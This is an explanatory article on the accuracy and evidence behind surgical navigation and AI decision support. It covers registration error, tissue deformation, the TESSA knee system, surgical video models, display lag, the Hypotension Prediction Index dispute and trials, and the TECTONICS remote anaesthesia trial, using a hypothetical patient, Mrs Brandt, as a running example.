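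Suppose Mrs Brandt's surgeon uses six vessel branches as markers, with a localisation error of 1.5 millimetres, and the tumour is twice as far from each axis as a typical marker, so d²/f² is 4 on each axis. FLE²/N is 2.25/6, or 0.375, and the bracket is 1 + (1/3)(4 + 4 + 4), or 5. TRE² is therefore 1.875, which gives a target error of about 1.4 millimetres. If the tumour were at the centre of the six markers, d would be zero and the error would be about 0.6 millimetres.

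The formula assumes that the errors at different markers are independent, equally large on average and the same in every direction. *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration* (Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick, 2010) extends the method to errors that vary between markers and directions. This version is often more realistic for ultrasound, which is sharper in some directions than others.

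### Why a small residual does not prove accuracy

The software can calculate the fiducial registration error (FRE) during an operation because it has both recorded positions of every marker, but it cannot calculate the true error at the tumour because nobody knows exactly where the tumour is. *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, a review, describes the FRE as the only accuracy indicator that surgeons can measure during registration, and warns that it can mislead them about accuracy at the target.

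On average, FRE² is (1 − 2/N) × FLE². This formula doesn't include d or f, so the expected residual is the same wherever the target is. With six markers and a localisation error of 1.5 millimetres, the expected residual is about 1.2 millimetres for any tumour position, but the target error is 0.6 millimetres for a tumour at the centre of the markers and 1.4 millimetres for one far from them.

The residual can even fall as the registration gets worse. If Mrs Brandt's surgeon used three points instead of six and d²/f² stayed the same, the expected residual would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 millimetres, while the target error would rise from 1.4 to 1.9. A rotation and a shift can fit three points more closely than six, partly by fitting the errors in those points. Fitzpatrick also ran 1,000 simulated registrations in which he dropped the marker with the largest residual, as some navigation systems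 appear to encourage. Dropping it lowered the average residual but raised the average target error.

Fitzpatrick tested whether an unusually small residual in a particular registration means an unusually small target error. He simulated 100,000 registrations with four markers on top of the head and a target near the base of the skull. The correlation between the residual and the target error was 0.004, practically zero. He concludes that a low residual is never a reason to cut closer than usual to an artery.

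Errors that affect all the markers alike are especially hard to detect. If someone marked every vessel branch 3 millimetres too far to the left in the scan, the program would include the error in the shift it calculates. The residual would be zero, but the tumour would appear 3 millimetres from its true position. Likewise, markers on the skin can line up perfectly even if the liver beneath them has moved.

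A large residual is more informative than a small one because it can reveal that a marker has moved or the equipment is faulty. To measure accuracy directly, researchers have to leave some points out of the alignment and measure the error at those points. A laboratory study of spinal navigation, *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, used five markers to align the scan and three others to measure the target error. However, those three were on the marker frame, so the study could not measure the error at a patient's vertebra.

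### Tracking and display

Surgical navigation uses registration to locate the patient's anatomy and tracking to locate the instrument. In optical tracking, cameras follow markers on the instrument's handle and on a reference frame fixed to the patient. Electromagnetic tracking uses small sensors in a magnetic field. It doesn't need a clear line of sight, but nearby metal can distort the field.

Optical systems locate a marker to within about 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres, according to *Errors according to the number of registered markers used in navigation-assisted surgery*. The error at the instrument's tip can be larger. If the tip is 250 millimetres from the markers, an angular error of 0.2 degrees shifts its displayed position by almost 0.9 millimetres, and a bent instrument adds further error. If someone knocks the reference frame after registration, all the displayed anatomy moves with it.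 A team can check for this by touching a recognisable landmark with the pointer and seeing whether the screen shows the pointer in the right place.

Optical tracking also fails when a hand or another instrument blocks the cameras' view. *LARK* (2026) describes a low-cost system that uses a Kalman filter, a method that predicts the next position from recent movement and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Such a filter can estimate the position while the markers are briefly hidden, but the estimate will be wrong if the surgeon changes direction during that time.

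The display may show the instrument on the scan or draw the 3D model over live video (augmented reality). Unlike AI that recognises structures in the video, an overlay can show a tumour below the surface, but its position depends on every earlier step. The software also needs the camera's position and the distortion of its lens. If the overlay lags by a tenth of a second while the camera moves at 50 millimetres a second, it will be 5 millimetres out of place until the camera stops. A flat picture can also make a deep tumour look as if it lies on the surface.

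Sharp graphics can hide all this uncertainty. In a comment that Fitzpatrick reproduces, the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett wrote that it was little wonder "surgeons want to believe that what they see is what they get". *Visual display for surgical targeting* presents an alternative that draws ellipses around the instrument's tip and the target to show where each is likely to be, with 95% confidence. Its developers tested the display on a covered Lego scene. The ellipses come from the predicted registration error, so they would not show that an organ had changed shape. (The incident reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, belong with approval and legal responsibility.)

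### Tissue movement

The liver changes shape after the scan partly because the surgeon handles it. *PIVOTS* (2025) also lists breathing, the heartbeat and the pressure of the gas that surgeons pump into the abdomen for keyhole surgery. The liver also changes shape when surgeons free it from the tissue that holds it in place and then cut into it.

Combining this error with the others shows how much it matters. If the errors are independent, their total is the square root of the sum of their squares. The inputs below are illustrative, not measurements from a real operation.

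| Source of error | Error (mm) | Error squared (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | 1.4 | 1.88 |
| Outlining | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Tracking | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Tissue movement | 3.0 | 9.00 |
| Total | 3.5 | 12.13 |

Tissue movement accounts for about three-quarters of the square of the total error. Perfect registration would reduce the total only from 3.5 to 3.2 millimetres, whereas halving the tissue movement would reduce it to 2.3. The total is a root-mean-square value, so some individual errors would be larger. If Mrs Brandt's tumour is 5 millimetres from the vein, she would benefit more from a new image of the liver than from better markers.

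### Updating the model during surgery

*The impact of 3-dimensional models and surgical navigation for open liver surgery* used ultrasound to update the model, with one electromagnetic sensor on the ultrasound probe and another glued to the liver near the tumour. Registration used pairs of landmarks, such as vessel branches, recorded in both the ultrasound image and the earlier model. The glued sensor let the system follow the liver as it moved with breathing or handling. A single sensor cannot measure how the tissue bends between itself and the tumour, which is one reason to place it close by.

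*Toward augmented reality in laparoscopic liver surgery using electromagnetic tracking*, a 2026 clinical study, applied a similar method to keyhole operations. The average target error was 6.3 millimetres (standard deviation 3.8), compared with the 8 to 15 millimetres the researchers cite as typical for such systems. They consider their system generally accurate enough for finding a tumour and planning where to cut, but not for continuous guidance while the surgeon cuts through the liver. For Mrs Brandt, a 6.3-millimetre error would be larger than the assumed gap between tumour and vein.

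Surgeons can also navigate from the ultrasound images themselves, which avoids aligning an old model with a liver that has changed shape. *Navigated hepatic tumor resection using intraoperative ultrasound imaging* explains that ordinary ultrasound is not enough because its flat images are hard to interpret and gas bubbles from electrical cutting tools disrupt them once the resection has begun. Surgeons leave tumour cells at the edge of the cut in a reported 14% to 22% of patients. Navigation for liver resection has not yet shown enough accuracy or clinical benefit to surpass conventional methods, according to the study.

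A CT scan during the operation captures the whole liver in its new position, but it takes time and involves radiation, and the liver can move again afterwards. *Augmented reality-driven organ deformation modeling*, a 2025 review, reports that systems with CT or live X-ray imaging during surgery performed significantly better than those that relied only on earlier scans. In one older study, live X-ray imaging and optical tracking gave an error of about 3.8 millimetres at markers on the liver's surface around the tumours. The error at a deeper tumour could be different.

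Surface matching needs no extra scanner. Software estimates the 3D shape of the part of the liver that the camera can see, finds the matching part of the model, and bends the model to fit. This is difficult because the camera usually sees only a small, noisy patch, from which the software must estimate how the rest of the liver has moved. *PIVOTS* uses a trained model to predict the movement of the whole liver from that patch.

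*Depth-Augmented and FE-Free 3D–2D Liver Registration for Laparoscopic Liver AR* (Davidson, Mazomenos and Clarkson, 2026) reports a test of surface matching on a public clinical dataset. The software estimates depth from the video and adjusts the liver's shape using a statistical model of how it can deform, instead of a slower physical simulation. The average target error was 14.73 millimetres, about half the width of Mrs Brandt's tumour, even though the liver's contours had been drawn by hand. Estimated depth improved the initial alignment, but a closer surface match did not necessarily mean a smaller error at the tumour. Surface matching therefore has the same weakness as the marker residual.

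The errors of 6.3 and 14.73 millimetres come from different patients and kinds of target, so they do not allow a fair comparison of ultrasound with surface matching. Both are well above the 3.5 millimetres in the illustrative example, which suggests that the example may allow too little for tissue movement.

### Accuracy in bone

Bone keeps its shape, so rigid registration suits it much better. Fitzpatrick describes a trial in 1994 and 1995 in which surgeons at five hospitals used markers implanted in the skull to navigate operations on 102 patients. The average error was below 1 millimetre.

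Recent results for augmented reality in bone surgery are less precise than the liver figures. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence's Ability to Explore Literature on Orthopedic Navigation* summarises several of them. In one study, screws through the back of the pelvis entered an average of 2.7 millimetres from the planned point, and their tips were 3.7 millimetres off. A meta-analysis of screws in the spine found average deviations between 1.3 and 5.99 millimetres, with 97.2% of screws in an acceptable position. Part of the difference is that these distances are measured from the plan to the final screw, so they include any slip of the drill as well as errors in navigation, while the liver figures cover only the error in locating a target before anyone cut. Bones can also move relative to one another, so a registration of one vertebra may be wrong for the next.

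### TESSA: a commercial example in the knee

Smith+Nephew's TESSA system applies this chain to reconstruction of the anterior cruciate ligament (ACL), which helps stabilise the knee. The surgeon drills a tunnel in the thigh bone (femur) and another in the shin bone (tibia), then fixes a replacement ligament in them. The position of the femoral tunnel affects how the new ligament works. *Marker-Less Navigation System for Anterior Cruciate Ligament Reconstruction with 3D Femoral Analysis* cites deviations with conventional methods of 2 to 4 millimetres from the ideal position.

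In the process Smith+Nephew (2026) describes, deep-learning software on Amazon's cloud servers turns an MR or CT scan into a 3D model of the patient's bone. During the operation, TESSA draws this model over live video from the arthroscope, the small camera inside the joint, to guide the placement of the femoral tunnel. According to FDA (2026), this type of device continuously tracks markers that the surgeon temporarily attaches to anatomy inside the joint.

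TESSA avoids the largest source of error in liver navigation because the femur does not bend. It can still fail if the AI draws the bone's surface in the wrong place or if a marker slips. The surgeon can check the overlay against the part of the bone visible through the arthroscope, which is not possible for a tumour deep inside the liver.

The FDA classified TESSA on 6 July 2026 through its De Novo route, which is for devices with no equivalent already on the market. The order covers first-time ACL reconstruction in skeletally mature patients aged 18 or over. It applies only to navigating the femoral tunnel, and only where the surgeon can use rigid bone as a reference.

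The order sets out the tests that devices of this type must pass. Manufacturers must measure the accuracy of the system and of the procedure in a realistic model, such as a cadaver or an animal, and check that the markers stay intact. They must also test image quality, delay and whether surgeons can use the device correctly. The label must include accuracy and precision figures. The order itself contains no accuracy figures, and its list of required tests does not include a clinical trial, but it is a short legal document and the FDA keeps the supporting evidence in a separate file.

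Smith+Nephew claims that TESSA helps surgeons visualise anatomy "with greater accuracy". It cites an internal report from 2025 and, according to a footnote, the comparison is with published data on standard techniques. This is weaker evidence than a trial in which surgeons operate on similar patients with and without TESSA, because differences between the patients, surgeons or measurements could explain the result.

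Research on related systems makes better tunnel placement plausible. *Advances in Augmented Reality in Sports Surgery* describes a 2023 study of mixed reality, which also combines virtual models with the surgeon's view. Tunnels drilled with it were closer to the planned position than those drilled conventionally. Patients in both groups improved significantly. *Research progress on the application of mixed reality technology* reports that, in meta-analyses of ACL navigation, more accurate tunnels often did not significantly improve short-term outcome scores, especially with experienced surgeons. It suggests that the main benefit may be in complex cases and for less experienced surgeons.

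Smith+Nephew has since announced the first US operations with TESSA, performed by Michael Banffy of Cedars-Sinai in California. Banffy praises the system for showing him the planned tunnel when he needs it, but the announcement includes no measurements of where the tunnels ended up and no patient outcomes.

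## AI guidance during the operation

Surgical navigation relies largely on a scan from before the operation. Other AI tools use live data from the operating room, including video from the camera, readings from instruments and robots, and signals from the patient monitor. They can label anatomy on the screen, warn that an instrument is pulling too hard, or predict a fall in blood pressure. In a large randomised trial, blood-pressure prediction did not reduce kidney injury or other complications.

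### From video frames to advice

Much of the research on surgical video concerns keyhole gallbladder removal. The surgeon must cut the gallbladder's own duct and artery without injuring the main bile duct nearby.

A camera that records 60 frames a second produces 432,000 frames in two hours, but software may need only 7,200 of them, one per second, to recognise the phase of the operation. A neural network reduces each of these frames from about two million pixels to a list of perhaps two thousand numbers, called features, that capture patterns of shape, colour and texture. A single frame is often ambiguous. For example, a clip applier looks much the same just before and just after the surgeon clips the artery. A second model therefore processes the features in order, carries information forward from earlier frames, and labels the current moment with a phase such as "clipping and cutting".

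The software marks anatomy by labelling each pixel instead of the whole frame, much as a planning tool outlines a tumour on CT. Some systems also mark where it is safe to cut. In *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 73 videos to highlight an "alert zone", the tissue below an imaginary line between landmarks on the liver and gallbladder, where cutting puts the bile duct at risk. Because the line is not visible in the body, the model has to learn it from examples that people have drawn.

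These labels can have high overall accuracy and still include serious errors. A phase model that labels 90% of frames correctly is wrong for 12 minutes of a two-hour operation. Those errors may not matter while the surgeon is washing out the abdomen, but they would matter just before the surgeon cuts the duct.

Safe zones are even harder for a model to identify. *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* includes a 2024 test by Protserov and colleagues in which a model marked "go" and "no-go" zones. The model found 82% of the area that expert surgeons considered safe, but only 48% of the area it marked as safe matched the experts' zone. These percentages do not show whether the excess area was mostly harmless tissue at the edges or included the bile duct.

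### Recorded video and live surgery

A model can perform better on a recording than it would in the operating room. Software that analyses a finished video can use later frames to interpret earlier ones, but a live system has only the frames captured so far. Researchers can also leave out recordings with smoke, blood or a dirty lens.

*Artificial Intelligence in Adult Cardiovascular Medicine and Surgery* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence for AI tools into three levels. At the lowest level, developers test a model on old data. At the middle level, called silent deployment, the model makes predictions during care but clinicians do not act on them. At the highest level, clinicians use the output and researchers measure some effect on care. Even then, only a comparison with similar patients treated without the tool can show that the tool caused the effect.

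Video tools for gallbladder surgery span all three levels, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*. SurgFlow ran silently during three operations. In the J-SUMMIT studies, software displayed anatomical landmarks to surgeons during 10 operations in one study and 20 in the other. These live studies showed that the software could run in an operating room, but they were small and mostly used selected patients.

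Some of the most advanced prospective work concerns the "critical view of safety", a check that surgeons make before cutting the duct and artery that enter the gallbladder. They clear away fat and scar tissue, free the lower part of the gallbladder from the liver, and confirm that only those two structures enter it. O'Keeffe describes a prospective series of planned operations in which an AI system agreed with blinded experts about this view in every case. This appears to be the systematic review's study of 40 operations, which compared the AI with three blinded surgeons and excluded most non-elective surgery.

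Agreement in all 40 operations is impressive, but the sample is small. If the system disagreed with the experts in 7% of all such operations, a run of 40 without a disagreement would happen about one time in 18. The study also compared the AI with experts' judgements, not with operations performed without AI, so it does not show whether using the AI reduced injuries. Bile duct injuries are too rare for a study of 40 patients to detect a reduction. At an illustrative rate of three per 1,000, researchers would expect 0.12 injuries in 40 operations.

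Another study that O'Keeffe describes is more relevant to difficult surgery. Its software ran live in the video equipment and did not confirm the view in any case where inflammation or distorted anatomy prevented the surgeons from obtaining it. This is encouraging because a false confirmation in an inflamed gallbladder could lead a surgeon to cut the wrong duct. However, withholding confirmation does not show the surgeon where the bile duct is.

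AI can also improve surgery through feedback after an operation. In a study by Wu and colleagues, listed in the systematic review, surgeons who received AI feedback improved significantly more at obtaining the critical view than those who studied on their own. The review gives a rise from 11% to 78%. This is stronger evidence of benefit than AI's agreement with experts, because the surgeons' performance changed. However, the study tested coaching rather than live guidance, and it excluded the more severely inflamed gallbladders.

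### Instruments and robots

A surgical robot can locate its instruments without AI. Sensors measure the angle of each joint, and software calculates the position of the instrument's tip from these angles and the known lengths of the arm's parts. As with optical tracking, a small error in an angle can noticeably shift the result. The calculated position is relative to the robot, so the system still needs registration to relate it to a tumour on a scan.

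Force is harder to measure. A sensor near the instrument's tip can measure it directly, but it has to be small and survive sterilisation. Software can instead estimate force from the current in the robot's motors, but the motors also overcome friction and the resistance of the abdominal wall where the instrument enters. The estimate can therefore rise even when the tip is not pulling harder on the tissue.

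The robot also keeps an event log of exactly when the surgeon moved the camera, changed an instrument, fired a stapler or switched on an electrical cutting tool. The log doesn't record anatomy. It may show that the surgeon used the cutting tool for four seconds at 11:07, but the video is needed to tell whether the tissue was a small vessel or the edge of the bowel. To match the log to the video, the robot and the camera must have synchronised clocks.

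Software can use these data to warn that an instrument tip is near a protected area or that a grasper is pulling harder than usual. The right force limit depends on the tissue. A fatty liver such as Mrs Brandt's may tear more easily than a healthy one, so a limit based on healthy livers could be too high for her. Magouliotis and colleagues list steadier instrument motion among AI's contributions to robotic heart surgery, but that is a form of control, whereas decision support would warn the surgeon without changing the movement.

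Evidence for advice based on instrument data is limited, as Alghoul and colleagues found for AI during surgery in general.

### Delay and lost signals

Every live display is slightly late. The camera has to capture a frame, the computer has to process it, and the screen has to draw the result. If this takes 150 milliseconds and an instrument is moving at 20 millimetres a second, the display shows the instrument 3 millimetres behind its true position:

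20 mm/s × 0.150 s = 3 mm

This error adds to any registration error. Mrs Brandt's tumour is assumed to be 5 millimetres from a large vein, so an error of 3 millimetres would be more than half that distance. If the surgeon slowed to 5 millimetres a second, the error would shrink to 0.75 millimetres, and it would disappear once the instrument had been still for 150 milliseconds. If the delay briefly rose to half a second at the original speed, the error would reach 10 millimetres, so manufacturers should report the longest delays as well as the average.

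A high frame rate does not guarantee a short delay. Software can process several frames at once, each at a different stage, and output 60 results a second even though each result is 150 milliseconds old. If the system delays the video and the AI labels together, the labels will fit the anatomy, but the whole picture will lag behind the surgeon's hands. If it delays only the labels, the video will show movements immediately, but the labels will trail behind moving tissue.

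The AI can run on a computer in the operating room or in a remote data centre (the cloud). A local computer avoids network delays and keeps working during an outage, but the hospital has to buy and maintain a powerful enough machine for each room. Cloud servers can run larger models and are easier to update. However, the system usually has to compress the video before sending it, and the delay varies with network traffic.

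Whether to run the AI on a local computer or in the cloud should depend on how quickly its advice goes out of date. Outlines on moving tissue are better computed locally. A 3D model made from a CT scan, such as TESSA's bone model, can come from the cloud because nobody needs it within a fraction of a second. A blood-pressure warning issued several minutes ahead can also arrive a few seconds late, although a hospital might still want it to work without the network.

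When the signal is lost, the display should remove the AI's labels and show that guidance has stopped. Leaving the last labels on the screen is the most dangerous response, because they will look current while the tissue moves beneath them. The ordinary video should have its own path to the screen so that an AI failure cannot interrupt it. The display must also distinguish "no danger found" from "no analysis available", because a picture without labels could mean either.

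The calculation used for lag also sets a time limit for old labels. If the surgeon can accept a 2-millimetre error at 20 millimetres a second, the system should remove any label more than 100 milliseconds old. The system with a 150-millisecond delay would exceed that limit even in normal operation. When the signal returns, the software should check the position again before it restores the labels. The hepatocystic anatomy review found that studies inconsistently reported delay, downtime, recovery from a blocked view and failure procedures, so hospitals often cannot compare systems on these points.

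### How the Hypotension Prediction Index works

Low blood pressure (hypotension) during surgery is associated with kidney and heart injury. The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), from Edwards Lifesciences, is meant to warn anaesthetists before hypotension occurs. For the index, hypotension means a mean arterial pressure below 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg) for at least one minute. Mean arterial pressure is the average over the whole heartbeat, so it is lower than the first number in an ordinary reading such as 120/80.

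The system takes a continuous pressure signal from a thin tube in an artery or, in some versions, a finger cuff. Each heartbeat produces a wave that rises as the heart ejects blood and falls as the blood flows away. Software measures features of the wave, such as how steeply it rises. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) reports that the developers examined 3,022 individual features and more than 2.6 million combinations, then chose 23 for the final model.

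The model is a logistic regression, which is much simpler than the neural networks used for video. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a total, z, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The value of p is 0.50 when z is 0 and about 0.88 when z is 2. The monitor shows a score from 0 to 100, and a higher score means hypotension is more likely. The formula is easy to understand, but its features and weights are proprietary, so an anaesthetist cannot check why the score has risen.

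According to the editorial *The Promise and Challenges of Predictive Analytics*, the original study used 1,334 patient records to develop the index and another 204 for external validation. In the external validation, the index had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.95 five minutes before hypotension. The AUC is the probability that the index gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case that leads to hypotension than to one that does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

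### The dispute over the training data

Enevoldsen and Vistisen argue that the developers' choice of examples made prediction look too easy. The developers took the hypotension examples from 5, 10 or 15 minutes before each episode, whatever the pressure was at the time, but took the examples without hypotension from the middle of a 30-minute period in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg.

As a result, every example with a pressure below 75 came from a patient who was about to develop hypotension. Patients whose pressure fell to 72 and then recovered were missing from the data. A rule that gave an alarm below 75 would never have produced a false alarm in this dataset, but would produce many in an operating room. Enevoldsen and Vistisen compare this to removing everyone under 60 from the group without hypotension, which would let a model predict hypotension for every younger patient and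 always be right.

They tested the idea with simulated pressures. Removing values below 75 from the cases without hypotension raised the AUC markedly and gave a curve shaped like the one in the original HPI study. The simulation showed that this selection could produce such a curve, but it did not measure how much of the real index's accuracy the selection explained. Of the eight later validation studies they identified, most used the same selection or showed signs of it. One that avoided the problem found an AUC of only 0.768, but it included just 77 episodes of hypotension.

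The problem affects what the model learns as well as its measured performance. If a pressure below 75 always means hypotension in the training data, the model has nothing to learn from the other features of the wave below that level. Enevoldsen and Vistisen therefore suspected that the index would mostly track current pressure. The practical question is whether it warns anaesthetists of anything they could not predict from the pressure on their screen.

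The developers and their colleagues replied in *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches* (Davies, Sessler and colleagues, 2024), which combined nine earlier studies covering 2,022 patients and more than four million data points. They took each usable point outside an episode of hypotension and checked whether hypotension followed, rather than starting from episodes and looking back. This is closer to how an anaesthetist uses the index, and it includes the patients whose pressure fell but recovered, whom the backward approach leaves out.

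The Hypotension Prediction Index's AUC for predictions five minutes ahead fell from 0.957 with the old method to 0.923 with the new one. Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately with either method, but current blood pressure predicted it just as well in their analysis. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues (2024), in *Hypotension Prediction Index Is Equally Effective in Predicting Intraoperative Hypotension*, also found that current pressure did as well as the index in a study of 100 patients.

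| Data | Time ahead | AUC of the index | AUC of current pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 2,022 patients | 5 minutes | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| Developers' 2,022 patients | 10 minutes | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| Developers' 2,022 patients | 15 minutes | 0.926 | 0.932 |
| Separate study of 100 patients | Within 5 minutes | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Davies and colleagues counter that mean, systolic and diastolic pressure are not direct features of the model, and that the index ranged from 7 to 98 at a pressure of exactly 75. This shows that the index is not a simple copy of the pressure. But 75 is at the edge of the range that the criticism concerns, and the lowest and highest of millions of readings reveal little about the usual relationship. *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients* cites a rank correlation of 0.99 between the index and current pressure, which means that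 the two rise and fall together very closely.

Davies and colleagues also argue that current pressure predicts future pressure for the trivial reason that pressure has to pass through 70 on its way from 80 to 60. Any quantity that changes gradually predicts itself well. In their data, heart rate predicted a future heart rate below 60 with an AUC of 0.973. This explains why current pressure is a strong predictor, but an anaesthetist still gains nothing from a complex index that performs no better than current pressure alone.

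Their most practical objection is that a pressure alarm would lead to too much treatment. Among patients with an arterial tube, only 18% of readings of exactly 72 were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so treatment at that reading would be unnecessary 82% of the time. But an alarm set at 72 would also sound at lower pressures, which are more dangerous. Mulder and colleagues tested such an alarm and found that hypotension followed 32.9% of its warnings, compared with 31.9% for the index at its default setting of 85. The simple alarm was therefore no worse than the index, and about two in three warnings from either were false.

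Davies and colleagues found an advantage for the index when they counted how many cases it classified better than pressure did. The net improvement was 7.6% with equal weight on false alarms and missed episodes, and 45% with a 10-to-1 weighting towards avoiding false alarms. The size of the benefit depends heavily on a judgement about which errors matter most. Edwards employed five of the paper's 14 authors and paid the journal's processing charge. These ties do not invalidate the analysis, and the paper's figures are among the best evidence for the critics' case.

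The data also lacked records of treatment, so a correct warning could count as false if an anaesthetist responded to a falling pressure and prevented hypotension. Davies and colleagues tried to remove these cases by looking for sudden rises in pressure, and their results changed little under different assumptions. A definitive comparison would need precise records of drugs, fluids and surgical events. Vistisen and Enevoldsen maintain their criticism in *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension* (2024).

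For Mrs Brandt, the simplest interpretation is that the index works as an early alarm at about 73 mmHg. Mulder and colleagues found that an alarm at that pressure agreed with the index's default alarm 97% of the time. Neither alarm could warn in advance that her surgeon was about to clamp a large vein, which can lower blood pressure within seconds. The index may also work less well in liver surgery generally. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* cites a study of 20 liver transplant recipients in which the index had moderate to low accuracy.

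### Did the index help patients?

Even a warning that adds little information might help if it prompts anaesthetists to act sooner. Wijnberge and colleagues tested this in an early trial published in 2020. The protocol, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, describes a plan to randomise 60 patients at one hospital. Both groups had the device connected, but the researchers covered it in the control group so the anaesthetist could not see the index.

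The main outcome was the time-weighted average of hypotension, which combines how low the pressure falls with how long it stays there. If Mrs Brandt's pressure was 60 mmHg for 10 minutes of a 200-minute operation and never otherwise below the threshold of 65, she would have (65 − 60) × 10 = 50 mmHg-minutes of hypotension, or an average of 50 / 200 = 0.25 mmHg. In the trial, patients had less hypotension with the index, but a lower average does not by itself mean that they recovered better.

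According to the editorial on predictive analytics, three other early trials with 267 patients in total found less hypotension with the index, but a fourth with 214 patients did not. The anaesthetists in the negative trial may have had too little warning, found the treatment instructions too complicated or ignored the alerts. In a meta-analysis cited by the larger trial below, patients treated with the index had about 10 fewer minutes of hypotension. The *PeriOperative Quality Initiative (POQI) international consensus statement on perioperative arterial pressure management* nevertheless called the clinical benefit uncertain, because robust trials of patient outcomes were lacking.

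Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues (2025), in *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery*, randomised 958 patients in a much larger trial at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, and analysed 917. The patients were 65 or older or had serious existing illness, and were having major planned abdominal surgery. In the Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) group, anaesthetists were prompted to consider giving fluids or drugs when the score rose above 80, and used other measurements from the monitor to guide the choice. Anaesthetists in the control group used their hospital's normal methods without the index. The staff who assessed complications did not know which group a patient was in.

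| Outcome | HPI group | Standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe kidney injury within 7 days | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median hospital stay | 6 days | 6 days |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The risk ratio for kidney injury was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.49), so the results are compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 10% to 5%, but kidney injury was less common than they expected, which made a smaller benefit harder to detect.

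The index did change treatment, as anaesthetists gave drugs to support blood pressure or the heart to 89.1% of the HPI group, compared with 76.9% of the control group. But Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues did not measure hypotension during surgery or how closely the anaesthetists followed the protocol. The treatment may have failed to reduce hypotension, or reduced it without protecting the kidneys. The control group also received good care, with 45.9% having advanced monitoring of blood flow from the heart.

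The treatment protocol could also be a poor fit for Mrs Brandt because her heartbeat is irregular. One of its measurements is how much the volume of blood her heart ejects varies from beat to beat, which helps the anaesthetist decide whether to give fluid. The irregularity would make that volume vary even if she did not need fluid.

Results could differ in other kinds of surgery. Magouliotis and colleagues write that using the index in heart surgery has reduced time on a ventilator and improved control of circulation. They also describe the field's evidence as limited by retrospective studies, so their review does not outweigh a randomised trial that measured patient outcomes. For major abdominal surgery, the evidence does not justify buying the index to reduce complications. A hospital that wants an earlier warning could first test an ordinary pressure alarm set at 72 or 73.

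### TECTONICS: remote support for anaesthetists

A hospital can have other clinicians check alerts first and decide which ones to send to the operating room. The Anesthesiology Control Tower at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis used this approach, with a remote team monitoring many operations at once. According to *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, a report on the pilot trial, filtering may reduce alert fatigue, in which clinicians receive so many warnings that they stop responding to them.

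The team included at least one senior anaesthetist. Its screens combined patient records with live data and alerts, and a machine-learning tool estimated each patient's risk of serious complications. The team could review the anaesthetic plan for a high-risk patient and send recommendations, or contact the operating room about an alert, but the anaesthetist in the room still made the decisions.

The TECTONICS trial tested this service from July 2019 to January 2023. *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* describes how the researchers randomised operating rooms each day to receive support or usual care, then followed the patients for 30 days. The remote team also watched the usual-care rooms but normally contacted them only if a patient might be in imminent danger. The final analysis included 71,927 operations, 35,302 with support and 36,625 without.

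| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium, among intensive-care patients assessed for it | 32.6% | 32.1% |

Neither these outcomes nor secondary ones such as hypotension and high blood sugar differed significantly. The trial was large enough to make a substantial overall benefit unlikely, at least at this hospital. For kidney injury, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 percentage points fewer cases to 0.4 more.

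However, most patients in the support group received little support. The remote team sent recommendations from case reviews for 27% of them and contacted the operating room about alerts for 6.5%. In a sample of these contacts, anaesthetists followed the advice about half the time. If the contacts about alerts had halved those patients' risk of kidney injury, and their risk was otherwise average, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only from 7.1% to about 6.9%, too small a change for even this trial to detect reliably.

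The comparison may also have understated the benefit because the same anaesthetists worked in both groups. An anaesthetist who was reminded about blood sugar in one operation might remember it in a later usual-care operation, and many of the hospital's anaesthetists had worked in the control tower. TECTONICS tested software, remote staff and messages together, so it cannot show how well its risk model or any single alert would have worked alone.

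## Risk scores before surgery and alerts after it

Decision-support tools used before and after an operation rely mainly on the diagnoses, drugs, blood results and nurses' measurements in the patient's record. A risk score estimates the chance of a complication early enough for staff to prepare the patient or reserve an intensive-care bed. A ward alert repeats a similar calculation after surgery and warns staff when the result is high. Several of these tools rank patients well by risk, but most of their warnings are false alarms, and their value depends on how staff respond.

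### From the record to an action

Suppose Mrs Brandt's hospital wants to predict kidney injury after her liver operation. The developers choose a prediction time, such as 8 a.m. on the day before surgery. The software then collects the data already in her record, handles any gaps and computes her risk. If her risk is 14% and the alert threshold is 10%, the software sends a message to a named person, such as her anaesthetist, because members of a team might each assume that someone else will deal with it. The message includes the recommended actions, which are to review any drugs that can harm the kidneys and to test her blood again the morning after surgery.

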